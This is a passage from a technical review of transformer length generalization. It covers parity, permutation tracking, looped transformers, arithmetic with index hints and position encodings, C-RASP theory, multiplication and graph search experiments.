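| Final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Labels for all steps | Loss on the steps fell, but the final answer never improved |
| Labels for all steps, with teacher forcing | Solved |
| Labels for all steps, with the filter | Solved |

The model trained on final answers also went through intermediate steps before answering, but its training did not specify what those steps should contain. Extra computation alone therefore did not make parity learnable.

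### Why permutations may exceed a single forward pass

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument that transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot track permutations. With limited numerical precision, such transformers can solve only problems in the constant-depth circuit class TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, a class for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This means that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into composing these permutations. If TC⁰ circuits could do this at every length, the two classes would be equal. The argument therefore assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

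Constant-depth shortcuts exist for tracking rearrangements of four objects, even though order matters there too, so order alone does not make the task hard. Such shortcuts exist for every solvable group, meaning a set of rearrangements that breaks down in stages into parts where order does not matter. The full set of rearrangements is no longer solvable once there are five or more objects.

Like Hahn's theorems, this limit does not rule out solutions that work up to a known maximum length. A network can compose neighboring permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), this is the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn. It needs log₂ N layers for N permutations, or five layers for 32 permutations and eight for 256.

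Trained models often do not find such a general method. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers trained to compose permutations learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer fell to chance on sequences of more than eight permutations, even with eight times the training budget of the paper's own design.

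### Writing down each state

A model that writes down the arrangement after every move needs only the latest arrangement and the next move to continue. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can express permutation tracking at any length. This does not establish whether training will produce the right weights.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer without position information to track state by writing out intermediate values. Each problem lists clauses such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁), where each g is an action, and then gives the value of x₀. The model writes the values of x₁, x₂ and so on in turn. At each step, attention has to retrieve the current value and the clause with the next action, and the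 feedforward network has to apply that action. In the proof, the feedforward network is trained first, on one-step problems, and attention is then trained on two-step problems.

How well the model handles longer chains depends on the actions. In one class, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as when turning a dial by some number of positions. Huang and colleagues trained a model on five-step chains with a six-position dial, and it was still almost perfect at 160 steps. In the other class, called symmetry actions, many actions have the same effect on the current state. Here the model tracked the place of one object as permutations from S₅ moved it, and 24 of the 120 permutations all move an object from place 2 to place 4, for example. Models trained on these actions generalized only to a constant multiple of the training length.

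Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors, which are other clauses in the list that happen to give the same next state. A model that attends to a distractor still gets the right answer, so training does less to focus its attention on the correct clause. In a longer list, this loose attention spreads over too many clauses. At the sizes they tested, however, a random clause gives the right next state one time in five for the permutations and one time in six for the dial. These rates seem too similar for the number of distractors alone to explain the gap. Another possible explanation comes from the proof. With symmetry actions, the feedforward network learns to weight the action and the current state unequally, which makes it harder for attention to balance the two.

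Repeated self-training fixed the problem. The model trained on five steps wrote solutions to ten-step problems, and the researchers trained it on those, then repeated the process at 20 and 40 steps. The final model was almost perfect up to 160 steps, matching the result for the dial, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for five-step problems. The method works because each model is still reliable at twice its training length. The proof shows that repeated doubling can reach the longest chain that the available variable names allow.

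This result is consistent with the limit that Kraus and colleagues found for written steps with a fixed vocabulary. In the clauses that Huang and colleagues used, every step has its own variable name, so the vocabulary has to grow with the length of the chain. These names serve the same purpose as the marker tokens that Kraus and colleagues recommend.

The format of the steps also matters. For parity, Kraus and colleagues describe a trace that alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1101, the trace is "even, odd, even, odd", and the last token is the answer. The model only has to compare the number of tokens in the trace with the number of ones in the input, without tracking its position in the string.

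When a value changes repeatedly, Kraus and colleagues record each change together with the old value. If a cell goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again, the record has two changes to 1 and one change to 0. These counts are enough to determine that the cell now holds 1, so the model does not need to find the latest entry. Transformers they trained from scratch on ordinary traces failed on longer parity and permutation problems, but both marker tokens and records of changes could improve the results.

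Models that write ordinary intermediate steps can fail badly on sequences longer than those they trained on. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, to write the full arrangement after each swap. The model was perfect on sequences of up to 32 swaps, the range it trained on, but was right only 0.8 percent of the time at 256 swaps.

### Recurrent and looped transformers

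A transformer can also perform more sequential steps without writing them as tokens. A looped transformer applies the same layers to the whole input several times. A recurrent transformer passes a vector from each position to the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input.

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) split eight layers into an encoder, which reads all the tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them in order. At each token, the decoder receives its own final vector from the previous token, along with the encoder's output. The researchers compared several splits with an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

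For parity, the models trained on strings of 3 to 40 bits with only the final answer as a label. In all three training runs, two of the splits were right on every 256-bit test string, while the ordinary transformer, which had reached 95 percent accuracy at 32 to 40 bits, was at chance. This is consistent with the earlier results because every bit counted, so the models had no hidden subset to find. The short strings in the training data may also have helped.

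For permutation tracking, the models trained on sequences of 32 operations and received the correct arrangement after each one. In the swap version, each operation exchanged two objects or did nothing. The ordinary transformer was right on 99 percent of sequences at the training length, but it was near chance at 64 operations and at chance, 0.85 percent, at 256. The recurrent design with four decoder layers reached 97 percent at 256. Composing 64 operations in pairs would take only six layers, so the theoretical depth limit does not explain the failure of the ordinary transformer, which more likely learned a shortcut.

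In the standard version, the operations came from all 120 permutations, and every model failed. Accuracy stayed between 0.5 and 2.5 percent even at the training length. Both versions require tracking the same states, because a sequence of swaps can produce any permutation. But the standard version has more single steps to learn, with 14,400 combinations of operation and arrangement (120 × 120) compared with 1,320 in the swap version. The models also trained for only 2,000 steps, which may have been too few. Models that pass vectors forward can probably learn the standard task, because a two-layer model with similar feedback in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* solved it at every length in its training range.

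Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was responsible for the gains. Without it, accuracy on both parity and swap tracking was near chance at length 64. When the decoder received feedback only after every fourth token, parity accuracy at that length was 99 percent, but swap accuracy fell from 100 to 20 percent. Feedback at every token is slow because it prevents the decoder from processing a sequence in parallel. In one timing test, training steps were about four times faster without feedback.

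Anyone using a looped transformer has to decide how many loops to run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that one loop updates every position at once and does not generally correspond to one step of the task. Some designs run as many loops as there are input tokens, while others vary the number at random during training.

How the number of loops is set affects what a looped transformer learns. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. Some runs remained accurate on much longer numbers, while others with similar training accuracy failed soon after 20 digits. Varying the number of loops by up to five in either direction made the runs more alike. A stopping rule learned during training gave the best accuracy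 and the smallest differences between runs on three of four tasks. That comparison used the best loop count for each input, which a real user would not know.

Wang and colleagues instead gave each loop its own training target. They turned the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into a loop and trained the prediction after loop k to match the arrangement after k moves. They also rescaled the internal vectors after every loop to keep their size from drifting. The table shows the share of swap sequences for which each model got the whole final arrangement right. All the models had trained on sequences of at most 32 operations.

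| Model | Starting point | 256 operations | 512 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, eight layers | Random weights | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer, four decoder layers | Random weights | 97.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, writing every arrangement | Pretrained | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one loop per move | Pretrained | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The two looped and recurrent models can't be compared directly, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is many times larger and had already trained on text. The two Qwen rows are a fairer comparison, and both models learned from correct intermediate arrangements. In a related test that asked for the contents of one box, removing the rescaling cut the range from at least 16 times the training length to less than 2.2 times. Replacing the intermediate targets with the final answer cut the range to at most eight times the training length.

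Wang and colleagues also found a way to train without intermediate labels. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so the model's answer to it can serve as the target for loop k. A model trained this way on problems of at most 16 moves answered 85 percent of 256-move problems correctly, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

Results still varied between training runs. With larger Qwen2.5 models, the best run was perfect at 256 moves, but the averages over three runs ranged from 58 to 81 percent. The models also had to stop at the right time, because a few extra loops after the last move made the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished. This gave 92.9 percent accuracy at 512 operations, almost the same as when the same models were stopped at the correct loop.

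## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Schoolbook addition has three parts: line up the digits, add each column, and carry. To add 653 and 49, a pupil writes the 9 under the 3 and works from the right. 3 + 9 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 gives 0 and another carry, and 6 + 1 = 7 completes the answer, 702. If aₖ and bₖ are the digits in column k and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right, the rule is:

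cₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, and rₖ = 1 if the sum is 10 or more, otherwise 0

When two numbers are added, each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), which a small network can memorize. Finding the right two digits in a long string and determining the carry are harder. A language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before it has computed any carries. In 381 + 619 = 1000, that digit depends on a carry that starts in the rightmost column.

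### Why alignment fails on longer numbers

A transformer receives the problem as one row of tokens, without columns. Suppose both numbers have n digits and the ones digit comes first in every number. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, the matching digit of the second number is n tokens back from the latest token, and the matching digit of the first number is 2n + 1 tokens back. For ten-digit numbers these distances are 10 and 21. For eleven-digit numbers they are 11 and 23, a combination that never occurs in training on numbers of up to ten digits.

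Ordinary position encodings do not solve this problem. An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector, and the vectors for positions past the training length are never trained. A relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, but here the correct distance changes with the length of the numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, examined the mistakes on eleven-digit sums of models trained on ten-digit sums. The models often added the digits next to the ones they should have added.

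Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated the effect of layout from that of arithmetic. Shintani trained a one-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which include all 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. The model answered 92 percent of the sums correctly. When the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, accuracy fell to 0.08 percent.

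Including the three-digit layout in the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44 percent, but the models still got almost no genuine three-digit sums right. They treated the answer's hundreds digit only as a carry, because it is always 0 or 1 in sums of two-digit numbers.

Larger models had the same trouble. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit sums and could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits generalized to 60 digits. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

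### Labels for matching digits

In 2023 and 2024, several groups got small transformers to add much longer numbers than those in training. A common change was to have the model write the answer starting with the ones digit. Each new digit then depends on two input digits and one carry, and the model can work out the carry from the previous input digits and the answer so far. In 653 + 49 = 702, the tens digits add up to 9 but the answer has a 0 in the tens place, so a 1 must have been carried from the ones and another must be carried to the hundreds.

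*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) also puts matching letters in front of matching digits. These index hints turn 54 + 37 into a5b4 + a3b7, with the reversed answer b1a9. The model can then find the right digits by looking for a letter instead of working out a distance. The test sums had 50 digits and the longest possible chains of carries. Once training included numbers longer than 40 digits, most of the 20 runs got every test sum right. No run did so with the answer in the usual order, though models could learn this version too after training on many more sums with long carry chains.

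Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with two changes to the position encoding. They used FIRE, a relative encoding that learns how attention should vary with distance, and they numbered the training tokens with random increasing positions from a larger range, so that the model would already have trained on the high positions used in testing. Their best model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and was over 98 percent accurate at 100 digits.

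That was the best of ten runs. All ten models had a training loss near zero and were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely with the random starting weights and also depended on the order of the training data. As with the sorting models, accuracy at the training lengths did not predict accuracy on longer inputs.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, moved the labels out of the text and into the position encoding. Their Abacus embeddings number each digit by its place within its own number, so all the ones digits share one vector and all the tens digits share another. During training, the numbering starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so training also covers the labels needed for longer numbers.

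The models trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits. They could add numbers of up to 120 digits, which is about the longest length covered by the position labels they had seen in training.

At about the same time, *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that also gives matching digits the same position number. Its input format was different, with zeros added to make both numbers equally long. The one-layer models extended further when they trained on longer numbers: to 70 digits after training on up to 10, to 135 after training on up to 20, and to 200, the longest tested in that experiment, after training on up to 30.

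| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed answer and index hints (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues) | Up to just over 40 | 50 | 100% in most of 20 runs |
| The same with FIRE and random positions (Zhou, Alon and colleagues) | Up to 40 | 100 | Over 98%, best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings and looped layers (McLeish and colleagues) | Up to 20 | Up to 100, beyond the training range | 99.1%, mean of 3 runs |
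| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | Up to 30 | 200 | Over 95%, median of 8 runs |

The table mixes best, mean and median results, so it does not rank the methods precisely. Cho and colleagues did compare position coupling with index hints, which they reimplemented because the original code was not available. Their models with index hints handled at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more.

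### What the designers supplied

In all these experiments, the designers solved the alignment problem themselves by marking which digits belong together. In most cases, they also chose the order in which the model wrote the answer. Cho and colleagues say their method instills the known structure of a task, and they leave tasks with unknown structure to future work.

The model still had to learn how to add and carry. Cho and colleagues inspected a trained one-layer model with two attention heads. When the model was about to write a digit, one head attended to the two input digits in that column. The other attended to the two input digits and the answer digit in the previous column, which together determine the carry.

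This closely matches a transformer that the researchers had designed by hand to prove that one layer is enough. Their design handles numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the internal vectors, which is more than eight million digits when d = 64.

These models therefore learned the column rule from short sums and could apply it 200 times in a row, but they did not discover place value. A teacher gives pupils similar help by showing them how to write numbers in columns. Longer numbers also need more labels, as with the marker tokens for written steps.

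### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues designed their index hints to test a broader idea about which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. They wrote solutions in RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops or branches because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighboring one, but cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

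They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution has a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

One of their tasks is counting. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. In plain words, the program for choosing each new token is:

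1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it.
2. Look at the latest token. If it is the symbol that ends the prompt, write the first number. If it equals the second number, write the stop token.
3. Otherwise, write the latest number plus one.

Nothing in the program depends on the list's length, so the same weights can work at any length. Models trained on lists of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect at 150. Models trained on lists of only one length did not extend to longer lists at all, as the third condition predicts. This may also partly explain why Shintani's models, which were first trained on only one layout, failed on another.

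The same pattern held for other tasks. Models extended to longer inputs when they sorted lists, found the most frequent symbol or copied strings without repeated symbols. They failed on parity, on ordinary addition, and on copying strings made of only two symbols. Addition has a short program when index hints are added, and parity has one when the steps are written out. Models extended on both tasks with these changes. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only that the programs predict which tasks models can extend to longer inputs, not that the trained weights follow the programs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) later added programs that repeat a step, which cover parity, addition and general copying.

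Because RASP-L has no complete formal definition, it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses C-RASP, a fully defined language based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, it counts each letter and compares the totals.

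Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner will extend to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. The learner is given the right answers for all inputs up to length n/2 and picks a transformer that fits them and is close to the simplest possible. Once n is large enough, this transformer is also right for all inputs up to length n. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule out all the wrong ones. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and does not search for the simplest solution in this way.

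They also proved that ordinary addition is not in the class of tasks with this guarantee. If one person holds the first half of the input and another holds the second half, then for any task in the class, the first person can send the second everything needed to finish the computation in a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length. In an addition problem, the second person would need every digit of the first number, which takes a much longer message.

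The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that the other four have none. Models generalized to the longer strings on the 13 languages but not on the other four. One of those four consists of strings in which the last symbol other than "e" is "b". A person could recognize these strings by reading from left to right and remembering a single symbol.

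### How long the training examples must be

The guarantee applies once the training inputs are long enough, but it does not specify how long. Yang and colleagues proved that no general procedure can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. In the worst case, the necessary length grows faster than any computable function.

Their proof uses equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x · y = z. Yang and colleagues showed how to write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it solve a given system of equations. This program differs from one that rejects every string if and only if the system has a solution, and the difference may appear only on extremely long strings. A procedure that computed a sufficient training length could therefore be used to determine whether any given system has a solution.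 Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no procedure can determine this for every system.

Yang and colleagues did find a limit on how long the training strings need to be for a more restricted class of C-RASP programs, equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision. Training on strings up to a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough to generalize to longer ones, and in the worst case at least one string of exponential length is necessary. Both results assume that the learner sees every string up to the given length and fits them all perfectly, so neither a lack of data nor poor optimization explains the need for long strings.

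These are worst cases, and many tasks need far less. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know of, but points out a paradox: the lengths required in theory are exponential or impossible to compute, while trained transformers often generalize to longer inputs after seeing fairly short ones.

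*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how the length and number of training examples trade off for transformers with fixed precision. Below a threshold length C, its theory gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. Above C, its upper limit on the error is proportional to 1/(N · p), where N is the number of examples. With a two-symbol alphabet, p is the chance of getting at least C heads when a coin is tossed once for each symbol in a training string.

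If C is 10, p is about 0.001 for strings of length 10 and 0.59 for strings of length 20, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again to 40 reduces that number by only another factor of 1.7. The 2021 addition results show a similar pattern, since training on longer sums helped where more data did not. However, those models don't meet the theory's assumptions.

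### Predictions against trained models

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared the results of training transformers with seven theories of what they can do. Each theory classed tasks such as parity, majority, binary addition, bracket matching and graph search as easy or hard.

The researchers then ran three kinds of experiment. First, they trained small transformers at input sizes from 8 to 256 and tested them at the same sizes. Second, they trained models on input sizes up to 32 and tested them up to 256, using nine position encodings and three model sizes. Third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off, because the theories cover only a single forward pass.

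The table shows how often three of the theories matched the outcomes. TC⁰ is the class of constant-depth circuits mentioned in the discussion of permutations, and the star-free theory assumes hard attention that can only look backward. The last row is a simple comparison calculated from the published outcomes.

| Source of the prediction | Same input sizes | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
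| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best of the seven theories in all three experiments. On longer inputs, it classified only three more tasks correctly than a rule that labels every task hard. For pretrained models, that rule did better than all seven theories.

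Binary addition was hard in all three experiments, as C-RASP predicts. But C-RASP wrongly predicts that the induction task is hard too, when small transformers learned it and extended it to longer inputs. This version of the language can only count over all earlier positions, so it cannot pick out the position that matches the current token, as ordinary attention does. The version that Huang, Yang and colleagues used can also refer to neighboring positions, and it can express some forms of the task.

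A correct prediction can also have the wrong explanation. Under several theories, parity is hard because transformers cannot express it. But Altabaa and colleagues found that models failed even to fit the training data, and they take this as a sign of a problem with training rather than expressivity.

### Multiplication and distant digits

Multiplication uses the same carrying rule as addition, but more digits contribute to each column. With the ones digits numbered 0, column k collects every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k:

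sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k, cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁)/10⌋

For 12 × 34, the column sums from right to left are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 = 3. Carrying the 1 from the 10 turns these into 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on ten different products, either directly or through carries.

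In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, using 80,800 problems. Models trained only on problems and answers got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of whole answers. They learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the answer first, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model did no better.

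The same two-layer architecture reached 100 percent accuracy with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written partial products and running sums. The researchers then removed eight of these tokens at each stage, until only the problem and the answer remained. The final model therefore had to compute the answer without writing any intermediate steps.

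Bai and colleagues partly worked out how the successful model multiplied. Heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at that position. When the model wrote an answer digit, heads in the second layer collected the products it needed from those positions. The model also represented digits with sines and cosines, like the networks that add modulo a prime. A linear readout could recover the running total sₖ + rₖ₋₁ far more accurately from this model than from the one that failed.

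The researchers concluded that ordinary training gets stuck because the model does not learn these links between distant digits. To test this, they trained a new model without written steps, but also trained it to predict the running total at each answer digit. It reached 99 percent accuracy, so help with an intermediate result made the task learnable, as it had with parity.

Not all transformers fail, however. McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers with Abacus embeddings on problems and answers alone, and reached almost perfect accuracy for numbers of up to 15 digits. Training took a day on eight graphics processors, and the models were accurate only within the range of lengths they had trained on. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent on their task. Their finding therefore applies to a particular way of training fairly small models,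 but the title of their paper makes a broader claim.

### A mirage of the layout

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes the diagnosis. Long multiplication on paper only involves neighboring digits. Wei argues that the distant dependencies are a mirage that appears because researchers write the numbers in a single row and ask a model to process them in a fixed number of steps.

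To demonstrate this, Wei wrote two binary numbers as a grid in which cell (i, j) holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, values move diagonally toward the first column, where they add up, and carries move along that column. Each cell needs information only from the cells next to it.

For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the diagonals of the grid add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the ones place. Carrying then gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35.

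Wei then trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell. It had 321 weights and trained on grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It solved every test problem with numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits), 683 times the longest training length. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the larger sizes.

The designer supplied even more of the algorithm here than in the addition experiments. The starting grid already contains all the partial products, and Wei used the correct rule to create intermediate grids, then trained the network to predict the next grid rather than training it on finished multiplications. The experiment shows that a simple local rule can multiply numbers of any length and that a small network can learn that rule exactly, but not that a network can discover long multiplication from problems and answers.

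Wei also trained five other networks on the same grids, including transformers. All five predicted single steps perfectly in training, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to softmax attention spreading differently as the grid grows.

The new layout removed the distant dependencies, but the transformers still did not extend to longer numbers, which limits how much the layout can explain. Wei argues that layout and architecture have to fit each other. The grid also keeps the long chain of carries but spreads the work over more steps, about 4,100 for 4,096-bit numbers, whereas the models that Bai and colleagues trained had two layers for each answer digit.

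The two papers are compatible on the main facts. A transformer that reads digits in a row has to combine digits that are far apart, and a small model may not learn to do this with ordinary training. In Wei's experiment, the difficulty also depended on the layout and the number of steps available, so it is not a fixed property of multiplication. In both papers, the small models that succeeded had correct intermediate values to learn from.

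## Searching graphs and chess positions

Byrnes doubted that training would lead a generic network to search through possible steps before choosing one. Three different findings can seem to answer this doubt. A network may choose the same moves as a search program without searching. It may compute a few future steps within one forward pass, where the number of layers limits how many steps it can compute. Or it may write out a search as text, which lets it explore, backtrack and continue for as long as the problem requires.

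### Connectivity in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest such path. The diameter here is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.

One way to test whether two nodes are connected is to use powers of the adjacency matrix A, which has a row and a column for every node. An entry of A is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the k-step routes from i to j, where a step may stay in place, so it is above zero exactly when the distance from i to j is at most k.

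In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can use this method on every graph with a diameter up to 3ᴸ. Each node starts with a list of itself and its neighbors. In every layer, attention matches nodes whose lists overlap and copies the list of one to the other. This multiplies three copies of the current matrix (as queries, keys and values), so the highest power of A rises from 1 to 3 after one layer and to 9 after two.

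Take a chain of ten nodes numbered 0 to 9. The path from one end to the other has nine steps, and two layers are just enough to find it:

| Stage | List at node 0 | Farthest node with an overlapping list | That node's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| After layer 1 | 0 to 3 | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| After layer 2 | 0 to 9 | | |

Nodes 0 and 2 both start with node 1 on their lists, so layer 1 copies node 2's list to node 0. The lists of nodes 0 and 6 then overlap at node 3, so layer 2 adds node 9 to node 0's list. If the chain had an eleventh node, node 10, two layers would not be enough. After layer 1, only nodes 7 to 10 would have node 10 on their lists, and none of their lists would overlap with node 0's.

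Ye and colleagues proved that a network with no negative weights cannot exceed this limit. Their trained networks, which were allowed negative weights, behaved the same way. Those with two layers were over 99 percent accurate up to a distance of 9, and those with three layers up to 27, but both were unreliable at greater distances.

Ordinary two-layer transformers did not learn the method from typical data. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, the models were almost perfect on new random graphs. When tested on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the models got almost none completely right. No path in those graphs is longer than nine steps, so limited expressivity does not explain the failure, and adding layers did not help.

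The models had learned a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected part, so a model can do well by predicting that they are connected. The shortcut fails when a graph has two separate groups in which every node has many edges. BERT similarly used the number of rules in a logic problem as a shortcut.

In the simplified transformer, the weights split into one part that computes powers of A and another that computes the shortcut. The training graphs determine which part dominates. When connected nodes lie more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the powers of A cannot link them, so gradient descent strengthens the shortcut to lower the loss. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the shortcut, because it predicts connections that do not exist.

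Ye and colleagues therefore trained the ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, and it also succeeded on the two chains. Training graphs can also be too easy, as one-layer models trained on diameters of up to 2 did not generalize to distance 3, although they had the capacity for it. The number of nodes stayed fixed, so these experiments test generalization to new graph shapes but not to larger graphs.

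Chains were also difficult in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), which reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on disconnected chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because a model can represent each node by a few coordinates and infer connections from those.

### Choosing the next step on a path

Connectivity only requires a yes or no for each pair of nodes. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) instead gave models a graph with one-way edges and no loops, along with a start node and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path between them. A problem's difficulty depends on its look-ahead, which is the length of the correct path or the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

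Training data also affected how well transformers learned to search graphs. Ordinary random graphs rarely require a look-ahead of more than two. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million problems of this kind had low accuracy at a look-ahead of five, even though some training problems were that hard. The researchers then generated a training set in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. After training on this set, the same architecture was nearly perfect, including on ordinary random graphs.

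To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and input tokens and traced which information reached the answer. Each node's vector stored a set of nodes reachable from that node. At every layer, attention merged this set with the set belonging to a node on its boundary. This happened for all nodes at once, and the distance a set covered could at most double with each layer. The researchers found this method in almost all the examples they examined from the trained models, but not in an untrained network.

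The models learned this search procedure without anyone programming it, but it can only search a fixed number of steps ahead. Five doublings would cover 32 steps, so a six-layer model can solve every training problem without always merging the largest sets available, and the models often merged smaller ones. This may explain why a model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 generalized to 13 and 14 but no further.

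Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the model size widely. Larger models reached an early plateau faster, but model size had no clear effect on how much training the task took. The researchers leave open whether much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, would do better.

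### Learning to search from final answers alone

Saparov's training set mixed easy and hard problems, and the easy ones can help a model learn a procedure that it then extends. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed that help by training each model on star graphs with branches of a single length. In a star graph, several branches of equal length lead out from the start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model has to name the first node on the correct branch, and it received only this final answer in training.

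A model that traces four of five links back from the goal still has to guess. Partial progress therefore gives little training signal, as it does in learning parity when a network has found only some of the relevant bits.

| Model | Method | Longest branch with accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
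| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 without written reasoning | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

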